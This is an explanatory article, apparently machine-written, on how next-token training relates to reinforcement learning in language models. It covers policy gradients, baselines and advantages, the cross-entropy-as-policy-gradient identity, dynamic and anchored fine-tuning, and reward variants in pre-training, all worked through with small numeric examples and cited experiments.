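# Per-step and whole-trajectory rewards in language model training: when next-token prediction is supervised learning and when it is reinforcement learning

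## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the network's parameters by two broad methods. In supervised learning, they make each token of existing text more probable, given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the update makes text with high rewards more probable.

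Large language models are usually trained with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common order as pre-training on a huge body of text, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then often a stage of reinforcement learning. Although the two methods have separate textbooks and vocabularies, both update a language model's parameters using the gradient of a token's log-probability multiplied by a weight, so distinguishing them takes some care.

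### States, actions and a missing reward

Reinforcement learning theory works with a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward and lands in a new state. Text fits this scheme directly. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_H$,

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t).$$

The state is the context, the action is the next token, and the next state is the context with that token appended. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A run from the prompt to the end of the answer is a trajectory, and its number of steps $H$ is the horizon.

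Appending a token has exactly one result, whereas a robot's push on a door can have several. All the randomness in text generation therefore comes from the model's own choice of tokens, as Yang and colleagues note. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that text generation also has no built-in reward, such as winning a game, so the reward has to come from a program that checks the final answer, a second model fitted to human preferences, or a language model acting as judge. Often the last token receives the whole reward and every earlier token gets zero, a convention that *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) calls the Zero-Reward Assumption.

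Take the problem "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" and suppose that the model answers in two lines. To keep the sums short, treat each line as a single token. The model opens correctly with probability 0.6 and adds before multiplying with probability 0.4. Four answers are possible:

| First line | Second line | Probability | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | pass |
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 + 5 = 16 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | fail |
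| 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | fail |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 17, with no working | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | pass |

The model therefore passes 52% of the time, once in a while by luck.

### Training on a model answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

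The cross-entropy loss is minus this sum, computed on a given text, which the asterisks mark:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid s^*_t).$$

If the given text is the answer in the table's top row, the first line has a loss of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ and the second $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. The total, 0.73, equals $-\ln 0.48$. Lowering the sum of the token losses is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole answer. SFT uses the pre-training loss but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

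The asterisk on $s^*_t$ means that the context, like the token $y^*_t$, comes from the given text. When the model predicts the second line, its context contains "3 × 4 = 12" from that text, although the model would have written something else four times in ten. This is called teacher forcing. It is efficient because the whole text is known in advance and one pass through the network gives the probabilities of all its tokens, whereas sampling generates one token at a time. However, the context beginning "4 + 5 = 9" never occurs in training, so the loss contains no term for what the model should write there. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, class next-token prediction as behaviour cloning, the imitation of an expert's recorded actions, and study how errors can build up over a long sequence.

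### Training on a mark

Now throw away the model answer and keep only a checker that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The aim is to maximise the expected reward over answers that the model itself writes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts. The parameters enter only through the probabilities of the answers. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient for one prompt is

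$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

$R$ does not need to be differentiable, so the checker can be any program. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so treating the answer as one action or as $H$ actions makes no difference here.

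Rewards may also arrive along the way. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and define the return from that step onward as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-t} r_H,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy gradient then becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

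*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the underlying theorem to Williams (1992) for tasks that end and to Sutton and colleagues (2000) for the general discounted case. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the exact gradient has an extra factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$, which practical formulas usually omit. $G_t$ excludes rewards from before step $t$. The usual explanation is that a token cannot affect the past. Siboni (2026) derives the exclusion algebraically in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*. The reward at a given step depends only on the text up to that step, so differentiating its expected value produces terms for those tokens and for no later ones.

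Tasks that never end need a discount ($\gamma < 1$) to keep the return finite. Answers end, so *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets $\gamma = 1$, as do nearly all training frameworks, according to Yang and colleagues. If the only reward is a final mark, token $t$ receives $\gamma^{H-t}$ times that mark, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the first token of a 1,000-token answer would receive about 0.00004 of it. A discount would also favour short answers, since their marks shrink less.

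If the weight $G_t$ is fixed at 1 and the text is drawn from a dataset, the formula becomes the gradient of the log-likelihood. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe SFT this way in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtain an exact rewriting in *Diversity or Precision?* by treating each token as a separate episode.

### Baselines and advantages

With marks of 1 and 0, a pass pushes up every token in the answer and a fail does nothing. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, such as the average mark, so that failures push down. The baseline may depend on the context but not on the token that the model happens to draw, and under that condition the expected gradient stays the same. *KL for a KL* (2026) writes out the proof for rewards on single tokens. It rests on one line:

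$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so equal pressure on every token cancels out.

The arithmetic problem can be used to check that subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. Let $p$ be the probability of opening with "3 × 4 = 12" and hold the second-line probabilities fixed. The pass rate is $0.8p + 0.1(1-p)$, whose slope is 0.7, so the average update should also be 0.7. The slopes of $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ are $1/p$ and $-1/(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.6$ the average update without a baseline is $0.6 \times 0.8/0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.1/0.4 = 0.7$. Subtracting the average mark of 0.52 from both 0.8 and 0.1 gives $0.28 + 0.42$, which is also 0.7. The subtraction reduces the variance of updates from single sampled answers from 1.09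 to 0.57.

Weighting each token by its advantage reduces the variance further. A token's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average token in the same context. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of eventually passing from context $s$, which is 0.52 at the start, 0.8 after "3 × 4 = 12" and 0.1 after "4 + 5 = 9". *TPPO* (2026) derives that when $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward is the final mark, the advantage equals the change in $V$ that the token causes. The correct opening therefore has an advantage of +0.28 and the wrong one −0.42. Weighting the first line by these numbers cuts the variance to 0.08. *OPPO* (2026) gives the identity that the advantages along any one answer add up to the final reward minus the starting value. For the top row of the table, 0.28 + 0.20 = 1 − 0.52.

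For a real model nobody knows $V$. Some algorithms train a second network to estimate it at every token. Others sample a group of answers to the same prompt, use the group's average mark as the baseline, and give every token in an answer the same credit. An average that includes an answer's own mark breaks the condition on baselines. However, Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, for a group of $G$ answers, this only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which a larger step size can offset.

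Shared credit is crude on any single answer. When the model opens with the mistaken line "4 + 5 = 9" and then reaches 17 by chance, both lines receive +0.48, although their true advantages are −0.42 and +0.90. The error averages out over many samples. Nine in ten answers with that opening fail, so the opening line's average credit is $0.1 \times 0.48 - 0.9 \times 0.52 = -0.42$, which matches its true advantage. Shared credit therefore requires more samples but doesn't push training in the wrong direction on average.

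### Three choices inside two words

The terms "supervised" and "reinforcement" each combine three choices that a developer can make separately: who produces the contexts, how often a reward arrives, and how many earlier steps get credit for it.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organized around who produced the training text. Training is on-policy if the current model wrote the text and off-policy if it came from another source, such as human authors, another model or an old version of the same one. The baseline identity shows why this distinction matters. Giving every token a weight of 1 on text from a dataset is ordinary SFT, which in the arithmetic problem pushes $p$ up by $1/0.6 = 1.67$ each time the dataset's model answer appears. With the same loss and weight on the model's own unselected answers, the expected update is $0.6/0.6 - 0.4/0.4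 = 0$.

Training on the model's own text with the supervised loss therefore needs some selection among the answers. Even with selection, the source of the text can still matter a good deal. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared two versions of this training for shortening a model's reasoning. One kept drawing fresh samples from the current model, and the other trained on a fixed dataset for an epoch at a time, over seven rounds. Training on fresh samples shortened the answers quickly and preserved accuracy, while training on fixed data shortened them only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy. This is evidence from one task, but both versions used the same loss.

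The distinction between on-policy and off-policy is also less sharp in practice than in theory. The software that samples answers and the software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. Engineers correct for this by reweighting each sample with the ratio of the two probabilities, and they usually clip the ratio to limit noise. Han and Hu show that the baseline identity no longer holds after clipping, so adding a constant to every reward can change the expected gradient.

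How often feedback arrives is separate from who writes the text. In the arithmetic problem, the model answer gives a target for each line, while the checker gives one mark at the end. A teacher who marked each line of the model's own attempt would combine self-written text with frequent feedback. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) describes real training methods that differ in these two ways. SFT gives feedback on every token of a text someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning with a checker typically gives one mark for a whole text the model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the text and a teacher model scores every token.

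How far a line's credit extends matters mainly when the model generates its own text. The first line then determines the context for the second, so its credit can include rewards that come later. In a given text, the second line's context is the same whatever probability the model assigns to the first.

Whether per-step rewards teach a model to favor immediate reward depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose a marker gives 0.3 for any first line that is a true equation, in addition to the final mark. "3 × 4 = 12" and "4 + 5 = 9" are both true, so both receive it. At $\gamma = 0$, where a line gets credit only for its own reward, the two openings tie and training favors neither. At $\gamma = 1$, the correct opening receives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 on average and the wrong one 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The gap is 0.7, the same as with the final mark alone, because a reward that both openings receive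 works like a baseline.

If the reward for "4 + 5 = 9" is raised to 0.5, training at $\gamma = 0$ moves towards the wrong order of operations, while training at $\gamma = 1$ still favours the right one, by a total reward of 1.1 to 0.6. The discount causes this short-sightedness, not the frequency of the rewards. Badly chosen rewards can still do harm at $\gamma = 1$. If the wrong opening earns a reward of 1.2, its total reaches 1.3, and a policy that maximises the full sum will always choose it.

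Developers sometimes deliberately leave later scores out of a token's credit. According to *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the usual implementation of on-policy distillation treats the text already written as fixed when it computes each token's gradient. Each token then gets credit only for the teacher's score at its own position, and not for the scores that follow, even though the model wrote the whole text. Summing the scores from each token onward would restore the missing credit.

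## Next-token training rewritten as a policy gradient

With every weight set to 1, the policy gradient differs from supervised learning only in where the tokens come from. Wu and colleagues at Tencent reduce this difference by keeping the dataset's context but sampling the next token from the model. They show that the average update equals the cross-entropy update if the reward is 1 divided by the model's probability for the correct token when the model samples that token, and 0 when it samples any other.

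### The derivation

Suppose that a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and that the model has only three tokens to choose from: "Sydney" with probability 0.7, "Melbourne" with 0.2 and "Canberra" with 0.1. The dataset continues with "Canberra". Write $s$ for the context, $a$ for any token and $a^*$ for the dataset's token. Cross-entropy training follows the gradient of $\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, and the derivative of a logarithm gives

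$$\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid s) = \frac{1}{\pi(a^* \mid s)}\, \nabla \pi(a^* \mid s).$$

Now bring in the rest of the vocabulary, multiplied by zero. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]$ is 1 for the dataset's token and 0 for any other, so the sum below has only one term that counts:

$$= \sum_a \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, \nabla \pi(a \mid s).$$

Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, this becomes

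$$= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

A sum weighted by $\pi(a \mid s)$ is an average over tokens that the model draws:

$$= \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big], \qquad r(a) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The last line is the policy gradient for a one-token episode. The reward is 10 for "Canberra" and 0 for the other two cities.

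The numbers are easy to check on the logits, the raw scores that the network produces and that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. For "Canberra" this is $(0, 0, 1) - (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$, which is the direction in which cross-entropy training moves the three logits. (The gradient of the loss has the opposite signs, because training lowers the loss.)

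Now suppose the model samples the city itself and gets a reward of 10 for "Canberra" and 0 for any other city. It picks "Canberra" one time in ten, which gives an update of $10 \times (-0.7, -0.2, 0.9) = (-7, -2, 9)$, and the update is zero otherwise. The average update is again $(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$. If the reward for "Canberra" were 1 instead, the average would be $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$, one tenth of the cross-entropy gradient. In general, the average update with a 0/1 reward is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the probability of the correct token.

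Nobody trains a model by drawing tokens in this way, and there is no reason to. The dataset contains the correct token, so the software can compute the average exactly from its one nonzero term. With a checker that only marked each drawn token right or wrong, the model would have to guess until it drew "Canberra". Supervised learning's advantage here comes from the information in the data, not from the form of the gradient.

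The identity also shows that supervised learning punishes wrong tokens as well as encouraging the right one, though people sometimes think only reinforcement learning does both. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting a baseline gives the wrong tokens negative rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example gives "Canberra" a reward of 9 and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" rewards of −1 each, but the average update is still $(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$.

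### What the identity leaves out

Training still uses teacher forcing, so the trajectories aren't on-policy even though the algebra treats each token as on-policy. Each episode lasts one token and ends before the drawn token can become part of the next context. Wu and colleagues credit this idea to an earlier paper by Ming and colleagues. If the model draws "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", the next prediction still starts from "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

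The same algebra works for whole answers, where the model does draw complete trajectories. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than the one at Tencent, derives it in that form. The reward is 1 divided by the answer's probability if the answer matches the dataset's token for token, and zero otherwise. For the arithmetic answer with a probability of 0.48, the reward would be 2.08. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so the model would reproduce it once in roughly 38,000 attempts and get a reward of about the same number. All its other attempts would get zero, however good they were, so drawing whole answers doesn't remove the limits of teacher forcing.

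The reward also changes with the model. The reward for "Canberra" falls from 10 to 2 as its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas a checker gives the same answer the same mark throughout training. Because the model receives a reward of $1/p$ with probability $p$, its average reward is always 1. No update can raise that average, so the cross-entropy gradient can't be the gradient of the average reward. The identity holds only if the software treats the reward as a constant while differentiating (a stop-gradient) and recomputes it for the next update.

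Finally, a changing reward and a fixed one can lead to different models. Suppose that a certain context occurs many times in the data, followed by "big" in 60% of cases and by "large" in 40%. Let $q$ be the model's probability for "big". Cross-entropy training maximises

$$0.6 \log q + 0.4 \log (1 - q),$$

whose slope, $0.6/q - 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.6$. The model settles at 60/40 and so reproduces the data. With a fixed reward of 1 for a match, the expected reward is

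$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

which rises all the way to $q = 1$. The best policy always writes "big". It matches the data 60% of the time, while a model that kept to 60/40 would match it only 52% of the time.

The factor $1/p$ keeps the model's probabilities at 60/40 under cross-entropy training. If the model wrote "big" 90% of the time, the average reward would be $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$ for drawing "big" and $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for drawing "large". The updates would then raise the probability of "large" until both averages reached 1.

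Where a context has only one correct continuation, the two rewards lead to the same place at different speeds. Most ordinary text offers a choice, though, and a model that always took the commoner word would describe the language badly. On a maths problem with one right result, always taking the likeliest route may be just what the user wants. The choice of reward therefore depends on the purpose of the training. (Reinforcement pre-training also uses 0/1 rewards, after a stretch of hidden reasoning.)

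### Dynamic fine-tuning

*On the Generalization of SFT* treats the factor $1/p$ as a fault in supervised fine-tuning and removes it. The method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token. With $p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid s^*_t)$ and sg for the stop-gradient, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \text{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t.$$

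This changes one line of code. Since $p_t \nabla \log p_t = \nabla p_t$, DFT follows the gradient of the probability, while SFT follows the gradient of its logarithm. The correct token now gets a reward of 1 regardless of its probability, so "Canberra" gets the small update $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$.

The effect depends heavily on the probability $p$ that the model already assigns to the correct token. The table gives the upward push on that token's logit, which is $1-p$ for SFT and $p(1-p)$ for DFT.

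| Probability of the correct token | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

SFT makes its largest updates on the tokens with the lowest probability under the model, while DFT makes its largest updates on tokens with a probability of 0.5 and very small ones on tokens with a probability near zero.

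Wu and colleagues justify the change by saying that $1/p$ becomes enormous for improbable tokens, which makes the gradients too large and the training unstable. That explanation doesn't hold for SFT as people actually run it because, as Li and colleagues note, the sampling probability cancels the factor. At a probability of 0.001, the reward is 1,000, but the model would sample the token only once in 1,000 draws on average, so the expected gradient on its logit is 0.999 and can never exceed 1. A reward of 1,000 would make the updates very noisy if the tokens were sampled from the model, but SFT doesn't sample tokens.

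The table suggests a better explanation, which is that DFT's effect depends on why the improbable tokens are improbable. Such a token in a worked solution may be a mistake, an arbitrary choice among several suitable wordings, or something the model doesn't know and ought to learn. Most of the gradient in SFT comes from these tokens, whichever kind they are, and DFT scales that gradient down to almost nothing. This helps if most of them are mistakes or arbitrary wording, but hurts if most are things the model ought to learn.

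One detail in the definition of DFT matters more than it seems to. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, while the loss above weights each token separately. Take an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The token-level version gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The sequence-level version gives both a weight of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, because

$$\nabla(p_1 p_2) = p_1 p_2\, (\nabla \log p_1 + \nabla \log p_2).$$

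The sequence-level objective maximises the chance of reproducing the whole answer, using a whole-trajectory reward of 1 for an exact match. The token-level objective instead uses a per-step reward with $\gamma = 0$. It maximises $p_1 + p_2$, the expected number of matching tokens when every prediction starts from the dataset's context.

Wu and colleagues tried both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and only the token-level version worked. Token-level weights raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 31.6. Sequence-level weights left it at 15.8, because the probability of a long answer is so small that almost no gradient remains. A compromise that used the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.22 for both tokens in the example) reached 17.2.

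In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned each of five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection and tested it on five sets of maths problems, averaging accuracy over 16 sampled runs.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
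| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

SFT sometimes lowered scores on the hardest problems. It took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9 to 12.6 on the olympiad problems, while DFT raised it to 27.1. DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates the team tried, so a badly tuned baseline doesn't explain the gap. Better data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. After training on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the same model scored 29.2 with SFT and 38.2 with DFT. DFT also gained when the model trained on its own correct solutions, which is a form of selection by outcome.

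On factual questions, however, DFT did worse than SFT. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries that people can answer from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The Canberra example shows why DFT struggles here. A model that assigns more probability to Sydney than to Canberra needs a strong correction, but DFT makes the correction a tenth of its usual size. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts.

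SFT raised the probabilities of the training tokens across the board, especially the lowest ones. DFT raised some and lowered others, so that more tokens ended up near 0 or near 1. The tokens near 0 were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. As the 60/40 calculation predicts for a fixed reward, DFT concentrates probability on one wording where several would do, and pushes the others towards 0.

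### Drift, and an anchor against it

If the weights come from the model's own probabilities, a token that gains probability also gains weight, which can raise its probability further in the next round. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyses this loop. It treats fine-tuning as maximising a lower bound on the expected reward, and proves that DFT starts from a tighter bound than SFT whenever the model gives different example answers different probabilities. As training goes on, the weight concentrates on fewer examples and the bound loosens again. The theorem concerns whole-answer weights, so it can't by itself explain the success of the token-level version. The paper's measurements did show the drift, with the KL divergence between the DFT model and the original model growing large.

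Their experiments on medical exam questions show that DFT can lower a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 questions and measured its average accuracy on three medical benchmarks. SFT raised the score from 31.4 to 33.4, while DFT lowered it to 29.2 in the main comparison and 26.0 in another table of the same paper. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1 and SFT 35.7. More data can therefore overcome DFT's trouble with knowledge, though in this case it took ten times as much. On programming problems, SFT raised the same model's score from 20.3 to 26.4, and DFT lowered it to 19.8.

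The remedy in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT) is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\, \|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ in the main experiments. In this order, the KL divergence grows when the trained model gives little probability to a token that the original model thought likely. It therefore acts directly against the habit of abandoning all wordings but one. The opposite order tolerates that habit, and it gave worse results.

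With the penalty, accuracy on the medical questions reached 42.0 after 10,000 examples. The original model contributes no new medical knowledge, so the penalty presumably helped by preventing the collapse onto a few examples. When Zhu and colleagues added it to ordinary SFT, accuracy was only 31.0, slightly below the untrained model. In mathematics, where DFT already did well, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. On Qwen2.5-7B, ASFT beat DFT by 30.5 to 26.0 with 100,000 examples but lost by 27.2 to 27.7 with 30,000.

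The anchor raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, because the original model has to stay loaded during training, and lengthened training by about a quarter. A variant that trains only a small add-on to the weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) needs 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5. Both take much less compute than actual reinforcement learning. DAPO, an algorithm that samples answers and rewards correct ones, scored 42.3 on the same medical benchmarks after 21.6 hours by the team's measure, while ASFT scored 42.0 after 0.65 hours. Running DAPO after ASFT gave 44.1, compared with 40.2 when DAPO followed SFT.

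### Reweighting as a change of target

Two analyses from 2026 place DFT in a larger family of methods that weight the tokens of a given text. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, ask what distribution each loss pulls the model towards. For SFT the target puts all the probability on the dataset's token. For a token with weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it is a mixture:

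$$Q = w\, \delta_{y^*} + (1 - w)\, \pi_\theta,$$

where $\delta_{y^*}$ puts everything on the dataset's token and the software holds $\pi_\theta$ fixed. DFT sets $w = p$. In the Canberra example the target is $0.1 \times (0, 0, 1) + 0.9 \times (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.63, 0.18, 0.19)$, and subtracting the model's present probabilities gives $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$, the DFT update.

Nine tenths of this target is the model's own prediction, which can't teach it anything. As the probability of the correct token approaches 0, the whole target approaches the model's own prediction and learning stops. Xie and colleagues replace that part of the target with a blend of the model's predictions and those of a teacher model, so the model can still learn from the teacher when the correct token is improbable. Their method scored highest in all ten combinations of model and dataset that they tried, though the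 comparison with DFT is uneven because the teacher supplies extra information.

Their tests of plain probability weighting are more useful for judging DFT. It beat SFT in five of six maths settings. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 15,000 solutions derived from DeepSeek-R1, where SFT scored 40.6 and probability weighting 32.2. In medicine, probability weighting scored 38.6 on LLaMA-3.1-8B against 47.4 for SFT, but it beat SFT on the other three models. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 48.5 before fine-tuning. SFT lowered its score to 40.4 and probability weighting only to 47.4, so the advantage there came from changing a good model less. The results include exceptions in both maths and medicine, so whether a task depends on maths or facts is a reasonable but imperfect first guess at where DFT will work.

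Li and colleagues analyse this family of rules through the gradient. Each rule multiplies the direction $(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$ by a non-negative weight, which can change the size of the step towards the dataset's token but can't reverse it. They compared several rules on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using LoRA, and the rules that give less weight to improbable tokens all did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 15.5 on the maths benchmarks. DFT averaged 32.8. TALR, which uses a power of the probability with a minimum weight, averaged 28.2, and ProFit, which drops every token below a probability threshold, averaged 26.9. EAFT doesn't directly use the correct token's probability. It weights each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, meaning how widely the prediction spreads over different tokens, and it averaged 14.4.

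DFT averaged 32.3 over three training runs on this model, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so its gain does not depend on a single run. The gain carried over poorly to programming, where DFT beat ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the smallest of three models but lost on the other two. In the larger loss, DFT scored 40.0 and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning scored 45.7.

Another experiment by the same group raises doubts about what models learn from DFT. The group's own method, SCALE, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and freezes the result. It then trains small gates that strengthen, weaken or reverse the change that fine-tuning made. The gates are trained on contexts from the example solutions, but their only objective is to lower the entropy of the predictions, with no reward for predicting the correct token. SCALE averaged 37.8 over three runs, well above DFT. When the group trained the gates with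 the cross-entropy loss instead, the score was 16.2.

Concentrating this model's probability on fewer tokens thus improved its maths scores more than training it on the correct tokens again. Part of DFT's gain may have the same source. The tests in *On the Generalization of SFT* sampled answers at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that spreads probability over many tokens often gets answers wrong because a poor token happens to be sampled. The large gains on the Qwen maths models fit this explanation, since those models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. It doesn't explain all of DFT's gains, such as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's rise from 2.6 to 18.2, and none of these papers separates the two effects directly.

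### Changing the reward during pre-training

The Tencent team uses the identity for a different purpose. They want to know whether a different reward during pre-training gives a better starting point for reinforcement learning later. For the correct token, with probability $p$, they replace $1/p$ with

$$r(a^*) = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the exponent is 1 and the formula returns to cross-entropy. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward and a positive one lowers it. The team tried −0.25 and 0.5, which change the reward only modestly:

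| Probability of the correct token | $\beta = -0.25$ | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

DFT would have a 1 in every row, so on the 60/40 data it heads for 100/0. The new formula instead balances at about 60.2% for "big" with $\beta = -0.25$ and 60.5% with $\beta = 0.5$, so both settings still produce a reasonable model of the text. Consistent with this, perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, converged to similar values under all the settings in the experiments. The entropy did change. The models became more confident with $\beta = -0.25$ and spread their predictions more widely with $\beta = 0.5$.

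The team also gave rewards to wrong tokens. One setting gives −0.1 to any wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely, which on average pushes down the combined probability of those tokens. Another gives +0.1 to wrong tokens inside the top 100, which protects plausible alternatives. Both settings change the direction of the update as well as its size, so neither is equivalent to putting a weight on the correct token's loss.

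Wu and colleagues pre-trained five models under these settings, each on 500 billion tokens. Two were dense models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and three were mixture-of-experts models with 5, 10 and 20 billion, which use only a small part of the network for each token (1 billion parameters in the largest). The 4-, 10- and 20-billion-parameter models were then trained on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, under the same reward settings. Finally, they had 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and a checker marked them. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after this final stage, over 128 samples per problem.

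| Reward during pre-training | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| $\beta = -0.25$ | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 |
| −0.1 for unlikely wrong tokens | 21.3 | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| +0.1 for likely wrong tokens | 21.2 | 14.7 | 34.1 |

The team concludes that a more confident model is the better starting point for reinforcement learning. A common intuition suggests the opposite, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model tries, and a model with more varied output should try more of them. Results on the two larger models support the team's conclusion, with both settings that concentrate probability, $\beta = -0.25$ and the penalty on the tail, beating cross-entropy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. On the 4-billion-parameter model, all four altered rewards score slightly above cross-entropy but within 0.2 points of one another,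 too close to tell them apart. The evidence is only suggestive, because the differences are small and each setting has only one score.

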